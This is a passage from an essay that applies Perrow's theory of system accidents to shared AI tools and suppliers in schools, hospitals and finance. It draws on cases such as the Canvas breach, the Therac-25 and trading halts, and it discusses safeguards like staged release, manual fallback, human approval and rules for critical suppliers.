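According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* (2026), the breach affected around 9,000 institutions worldwide. Canvas shut down during final exams at many American universities, and the University of Texas at San Antonio postponed its Friday exams. Langreo and Prothero's *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools* (2026) also reports disruption at many schools. None of these accounts attributes the attack to AI.

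Teaching recovered quickly because the interruption was short and exams could be postponed for a few days. Scroxton (2026), in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, reports that the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre found no evidence that the intruder had moved from Canvas into universities' other systems. The Centre judged that most losses came from responding to the breach rather than from interrupted work.

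The timing of the shutdown affected the harm as much as its length did. A day without Canvas in the middle of a term might delay some homework, but in exam week it can stop students from finishing a course on time. Hautala and colleagues quote Weick's observation that the same parts of an organisation can be tightly coupled at one moment and loosely coupled at the next.

As in the cloud outage of October 2025, the institutions failed together because they shared a supplier, even though they had only loose ties to one another.

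Schools also have few substitutes for the whole platform, though teachers can replace parts of it with e-mail or paper. By August, schools were using Canvas again despite their security concerns. *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack* (Mangrum, 2026) reports that experts thought it probably unfeasible for local school districts to build their own platforms.

Data theft is harder to reverse than a postponed exam. The intruder obtained names, e-mail addresses, student numbers and private messages, although the University of Michigan's *Nationwide Canvas Security Incident FAQ* says that Instructure found no sign of stolen passwords or coursework. Education Week (2026) reports that Instructure reached a deal with the hackers to delete the data but did not disclose whether it had paid them. Such a deal may not hold. PowerSchool, another widely used school platform,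 paid a ransom after a 2024 attack, but the hacker later tried to extort individual districts.

### Whether a slow decline could be a system accident

Perrow wrote mainly about systems that could cause catastrophes. Harm in education is usually slower, affects many people a little and can often be partly undone. If most schools adopted the same AI tool and it set a million pupils back by a week each year, the yearly loss would be a million pupil-weeks of learning, but no school would look worse than its neighbours. A poor teacher who sets 30 pupils back by ten weeks each causes a loss of only 300 pupil-weeks, but a parent or head teacher will probably notice.

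If one flaw in the tool caused the whole decline, it would not be a system accident, because no separate failures would have interacted. It would be a component failure accident if the designers had anticipated this path to harm. The case for calling it a system accident would be stronger if several changes combined in a way nobody expected. For example, pupils might get higher marks by using AI to finish their homework, and teachers might respond by moving on to harder topics sooner. An AI marker might then give high marks to fluent answers that hide how little the pupils understand. The marks would look reassuring at every stage, as the rising water level did at Three Mile Island.

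Tight coupling is harder to establish when a decline takes several years, but people can use that time to respond only once they notice the problem. If a country tests its pupils every four years and needs three rounds of results to be sure of a trend, a child who was six at the first round is 14 by the third. The school system could still change course, but that child could not easily repeat eight years of school.

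Another of Perrow's categories, the "eco-system accident", fits better. In *Normal Accidents*, he uses the term for cases in which people disturb a larger system without realising it. The US Army, for instance, pumped contaminated water into a deep well near Denver. Earthquakes began about six weeks later, in an area that had not had one for 81 years, and stopped only about two years after the pumping did. Perrow observed that people often cannot easily trace such harm to its source. A decline in learning would also be hard to trace to AI, because it could also come from changes in teaching, family life or phone use.

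There is experimental evidence that AI can reduce learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, from 2024, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. These students did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI, and about as well in the exam.

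The experiment supports the worry about a common tool, because the chatbot improved the results that teachers would see first but worsened the ones that mattered. The harm also depended on the chatbot's design, which a supplier could fix for every school at once. But one experiment in one subject cannot show that learning has declined across a country. National test scores are not conclusive either, because average maths scores in richer countries fell sharply in the international PISA tests between 2018 and 2022, before AI chatbots were in common use. So a further fall could also have causes other than AI.

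### AI tutors as another way to learn

AI tutors can loosen coupling by giving students another way to reach the same goal. In an experiment Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025, students in a Harvard physics course learned more than twice as much from a specially designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material, and most took less time with the tutor. The tutor worked from step-by-step solutions the researchers had prepared, and the experiment covered only two lessons, so a general chatbot used for a whole year might not do as well.

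Such a tutor could be particularly useful in subjects where each topic depends on the last. A pupil who misses two weeks of algebra may struggle with everything that builds on it. With a good tutor, the pupil could catch up in the evenings before the class moves on. When students fail a required course, a university could also let them study with a tutor and retake the exam within weeks, which would remove much of the delay that Paz describes.

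AI marking can also give schools more time. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent who re-marked the essays in Lowell, still thinks quick AI scores could help schools plan improvements. If teachers learn in June rather than October that a class has misunderstood fractions, they have the summer to prepare new lessons.

These benefits depend on keeping the older methods. A school that adds an AI tutor and keeps its maths teacher has two ways to teach algebra. If it replaces the teacher with the tutor, it has only one, and a fault in the tutor would affect every school that has made the same choice.

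## Ways to loosen coupling and what they cost

A school that keeps its maths teacher after buying an AI tutor is paying for a backup it may seldom need. Most ways of loosening coupling involve a similar trade-off. The table lists seven of these ways.

| Measure | Trait it changes | Cost while everything works |
|---|---|---|
| Modular design | Adds planned buffers between parts | Duplicate equipment and extra handovers |
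| Buffers and deliberate delays | Let the next step carry on, or wait | Storage, idle stock and slower service |
| Automatic trading halts | Let a fast process stop for a while | People with good reasons to trade cannot |
| Staged release with rollback | Adds delay, and keeps the old version as a substitute | Improvements arrive later |
| Several independent suppliers | Add substitutes | Higher fees, and more systems to learn |
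| Practised manual fallback | Adds a second method | Time for drills |
| Human approval | Adds delay, and slack if the person can really check | Staff time and waiting |

### Air traffic control

Perrow's example of success is air traffic control. In *Normal Accidents*, he suggests that many processes start out complex and tightly coupled, and that people reduce the complexity and coupling as they gain experience. He credits the improvement in air traffic control to better organisation and "technological fixes", which made possible the separation rules and narrow lanes mentioned earlier.

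Suppose two airliners fly at the same height, five nautical miles apart, a common minimum under radar control. If the one behind is 60 knots faster, it closes the gap in five minutes, so a controller has time to notice and turn one of them. If they fly towards each other at 480 knots each, they meet in about 19 seconds. Spacing therefore loosens the coupling between aircraft that fly the same way. Lanes and assigned heights prevent most head-on encounters, which makes the system more linear.

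Perrow did not measure how much each change contributed. In the 1999 edition, he accepted a journalist's observation that controllers mainly tried to fit as many aircraft as possible into the airports, within the limits of safety. Better control can create slack, but airlines and airports may then fill it with more flights.

### Modules and independent suppliers

Perrow's general remedy was to divide a system into modules, parts that can each fail without bringing down the rest. In his 2012 article, he added that engineers can test and improve modules separately. He compared two nineteenth-century American textile regions. The giant mills of New England were very efficient but vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods. Around Philadelphia, an equally large industry consisted of small firms, and if one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Both regions still declined because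 of foreign competition and cheaper labour in the southern states, so modules gave little protection against a pressure that affected every firm.

He also thought American finance had been more modular while the law separated commercial banks from investment banks, which it did until 1999. He argued that the concentration that followed magnified the 2008 financial crisis. This example is less convincing because Lehman Brothers, whose collapse greatly worsened the crisis, was mainly an investment bank, and the old rule would not have stopped other firms from trading with it.

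An organisation can treat an AI tool as a module by limiting what the tool can change. If a hospital's note-writing tool can only save drafts, a wrong note cannot alter a prescription until someone files it. This limit does not help if the tools on both sides of it use the same faulty model.

A second supplier can replace a whole service if the first one fails. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once, so that payments can continue if one cloud fails. The substitute is already running, so nobody has to start it in an emergency. But this is the company's description of its design, not evidence of how it performed in an outage. Keeping records consistent across several clouds also adds complexity. Two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud, so a customer should ask what each one depends on.

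### Delays and trading halts

A deliberate delay works best when it applies only to risky cases. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reason to suspect fraud. Other payments go through at the normal speed. If nobody uses that time to investigate, the hold only postpones the fraud.

Stock exchanges use automatic halts because people cannot intervene fast enough. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

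The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is good evidence that even a short halt can help. A safeguard stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. American regulators later found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that the price soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling because trading in them had not stopped. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. A halt in one market may therefore do little for connected markets.

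Halts can also make people rush. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, prices reached the second limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Share prices were already falling and the two limits were very close together, so the failure does not show that all halts are harmful.

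A halt, like the payroll team's limit on payments, suits work that can stop safely, such as ordering building materials. It is much less suited to a ventilator, which needs a safe way to keep running.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a supplier gives a change to a small group first and waits before extending it. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update went to customers everywhere at once and, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of those computers first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for updates of this kind.

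Rollback, or returning to the previous version, was not enough to fix the failures at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction automatically. At Knight Capital, removing the new code made the faulty trading worse. A company therefore needs to test its rollback as carefully as the change itself.

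An AI supplier can restore an older model but cannot undo the e-mails the new one sent or the building panels it ordered. A staged release catches only the harm that appears before the next stage. One chatbot helped the Turkish maths students do better on practice problems but left them worse prepared for the exam, so a school that tested it for a week would probably have approved it.

### Practised manual fallback

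Operators can manually separate parts of a system that automatic controls keep connected. Perrow describes chemical plant operators who overrode the central controls, isolated the affected parts and shut them down by hand. Operators can do this only if they understand the plant and if the controls still respond to them.

A manual method is usually slower, so it needs extra staff or a lighter workload. During the New York telephone failure of 1991, air traffic controllers could rely on short-range radios partly because the FAA halted traffic at the airports. A hospital can postpone routine appointments but has much less control over how many emergency patients arrive.

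Practising for a computer failure need not take up many appointments. If a clinic is open 250 days a year, works on paper for four half-days and sees 70 per cent of its usual number of patients during those drills, it loses about 0.24 per cent of the year's appointments. But a planned drill can be misleadingly easy. If staff print the day's patient list from the computer beforehand, they learn little about how they would manage if it failed without warning.

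### When human approval adds slack

Bianchi and colleagues considered a self-driving car that uses a language model to communicate with its driver. They proposed reducing coupling with a screen that asks the driver to confirm an operation before the car carries it out. This could work well for a change of destination but would be dangerous for emergency braking, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to read and respond.

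Approval can fail to prevent harm even when there is time to stop, as it did with the Therac-25, the radiation machine whose operators got used to restarting it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds, displayed the message "H-tilt" and indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", which was standard procedure. The machine stopped again with the same reading. After four attempts to continue, it locked itself, and a technician found nothing wrong. The manufacturer's technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200.

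Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had led her to believe that an overdose was almost impossible. The six known overdoses took place between June 1985 and January 1987.

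The operators' habit was understandable. If a machine stops 40 times a day, 250 working days a year, and only one of those 10,000 stops signals danger, an operator who always presses P makes the right choice 99.99 per cent of the time. Telling operators to be more careful would not show them how to recognise the dangerous stop.

After the Hamilton accident, a Canadian regulator asked the manufacturer to make dose-rate faults end the treatment so that operators could not continue it. The manufacturer instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. Investigators later found related software problems in an earlier model, the Therac-20, but these had injured nobody because that machine also had hardware that blocked unsafe operation. A barrier that did not rely on the software or the operator's attention worked much better than having the operator approve each retry.

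Human checks can still be effective, even under great pressure. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip costing 46 cents produced false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. American bomber crews started their engines. Staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, established in less than three minutes that the second warning was false, because neither satellites nor radar showed any missiles. The two cases differ on most of the conditions that make approval useful:

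| Condition | Therac-25 in Hamilton | NORAD |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | The operator could have stopped, but a technician who checked the machine found no fault. | Less than three minutes was enough. |
| Independent information | The operator relied on the machine's own false reading. | Satellites and radar gave separate evidence. |
| Authority to refuse | The operator could stop, but normal procedure was to proceed. | Staff could declare the warning false. |
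| Few false alarms | Operators were used to frequent stops. | False alarms were common, but Perrow thought staff probably had well-practised responses. |

Checking is easier when there are few false alarms, but the NORAD case suggests that people can cope with more of them if they have a quick, independent test. Without such a test, extra time may not help much. People also need real authority to act on what they find. A nurse who is allowed to reject an AI recommendation but has to justify every rejection to a manager will probably reject too few.

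Mikey Dickerson, writing in Military Times, calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". This is a fair criticism of the Therac-25, but organisations can design the job differently. Suppose an AI agent proposes 200 changes a day to a builder's schedule and orders, and a manager has seven hours to check them, or about two minutes each. If the software can safely make the 180 easily reversed changes on its own, the manager has 21 minutes for each of the other 20. Someone should still check a sample of the 180, because the software may have misjudged which ones are easy to reverse.

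### Uses that people should abandon

Perrow thought some dangerous systems could not be made safe enough. In *Accidents, Normal*, he gives three choices for systems with extensive catastrophic potential: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled. He favoured abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power. In 2012, he again favoured abandoning existing nuclear plants because he thought nobody could make them modular.

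A hospital can give up one use of AI and keep others, even if, as Bianchi and colleagues write, "abandoning AI is not an option". Suppose hundreds of hospitals let the same model set drug doses on infusion pumps without approval. This prevents 50 deaths a year, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that kills 1,000 patients. The fault causes an average of ten deaths a year, so the model saves a net average of 40 lives a year.

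Perrow rejected this kind of cost-benefit calculation as the main test. He gave special weight to the size of a possible catastrophe and to victims who had not chosen the risk. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* objects that he too measures catastrophe largely by counting deaths, and that he says little about the economic costs of abandoning a technology. The objection is relevant here because switching off the pumps' model would also lead to deaths.

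Redesign could avoid much of this dilemma. Each pump could have a fixed maximum dose that the model cannot change, and hospitals could install updates in different weeks. If only a tenth of the hospitals received a faulty update before someone noticed, the fault might kill 100 patients instead of 1,000. If the makers could not provide such limits, hospitals could restrict the model to advising nurses, and abandon it only as a last resort. Perrow's argument applies much less to an AI tool that marks homework or schedules painters, because neither could plausibly kill hundreds of people at once.

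### Rules for critical suppliers

Finance has the clearest rules about shared suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms record their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that regulators use these records to decide which suppliers are critical. Regulators consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, the functions it supports and how easily firms could replace it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the first list, from November 2025, named 19 critical suppliers.

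The UK has a similar regime. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), three regulators began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added five more firms in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Tech Monitor reports that the first four must, among other duties, test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

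These rules may make suppliers fail less often and recover faster, but they do not give a bank a substitute supplier by themselves. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. DORA goes somewhat further by requiring firms to plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. Such a plan helps only if another supplier has enough capacity when many customers want to move at once.

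The rules cover AI through the cloud companies they apply to, which also sell it. UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies* reports that the EU list did not yet include any company that specialises only in AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though regulators expect to add some. In the UK, a parliamentary committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

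Hospitals, builders and schools have less protection of this kind. British oversight of the designated firms covers only their services to finance, so hospitals and schools that use the same clouds can benefit only indirectly. In the United States, the Treasury helps run a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Its mandate is also in finance, although FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* says it has tried to share what it learns with other sectors.

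Health care comes closest to having equivalent rules. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many health care organisations to plan for interruptions and manage risks from their suppliers. American rules on electronic health records require hospitals to have emergency plans. A British cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 included a power to designate critical suppliers to essential services, such as companies that run diagnostic tests for the National Health Service.

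NIS2 does not list construction as a sector and lets each country decide whether to include schools and universities. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, among other duties, for AI that marks students' work or selects applicants. But it regulates particular uses of AI and does not address the danger of thousands of schools depending on one platform.

### Why organisations remove slack

Suppose a company could spend £40,000 a year on spare capacity to prevent an outage that would cost it £300,000 about once every ten years. The spare capacity would save the company an average of £30,000 a year, so it has a financial reason not to buy it. If the outage would also cost its customers £300,000, the average saving to everyone is £60,000 a year, and the spare capacity is worth having. Competition makes it harder for the company to pay for a benefit when half of it goes to customers, which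 is one argument for regulation.

Pressure to save time can remove slack even when someone knows a safer method. In 1967, the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* had to reach a Welsh port in time for high water or wait five days for another suitable tide. He took a more direct route through the Isles of Scilly to save about six hours. Fishing boats delayed his turn, he was travelling at full speed, and he had forgotten to switch off the automatic steering. The ship struck rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow judged that pressure to deliver on time had moved the voyage towards tight coupling and complexity.

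The benefit of a safety measure can be lost to higher production in the same way. The 1985 review reports that Perrow concluded new safety technology at sea had increased the pressure to produce more without reducing the costs of accidents to society.

Slack can also hide problems. *Book Review* points out that a tightly coupled assembly line can respond quickly to a fault and avoid a long run of defective products. Suppose one machine makes a part and nobody would notice a defect until the next station. With 200 parts stored between them, the machine could make 200 bad ones before the first reaches that station, compared with only ten if ten parts were stored. The larger store protects production from a breakdown but delays the discovery of a defect. Staged releases of security repairs create a similar conflict. If a supplier spreads a repair over five days, the last customers remain exposed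 for five days to attackers who may already know about the flaw.

Loose ties between organisations can delay warnings too. A Therac-25 overdose at one hospital did not cause an overdose at another, but other hospitals did not hear about the first accident until more had happened. In February 1986, the manufacturer told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no similar incidents. The next month, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose.

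A national reporting system in aviation spread warnings between airlines without linking their daily operations more closely. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and a message from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA didn't have one. The national system began in 1975 under NASA, which was independent of the aviation regulator. Except in extreme cases, it protected people from punishment for the mistakes they reported, and it received over 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wanted similar systems for nuclear power and shipping. Hospitals, builders and schools could use one to share reports of mistakes by AI.
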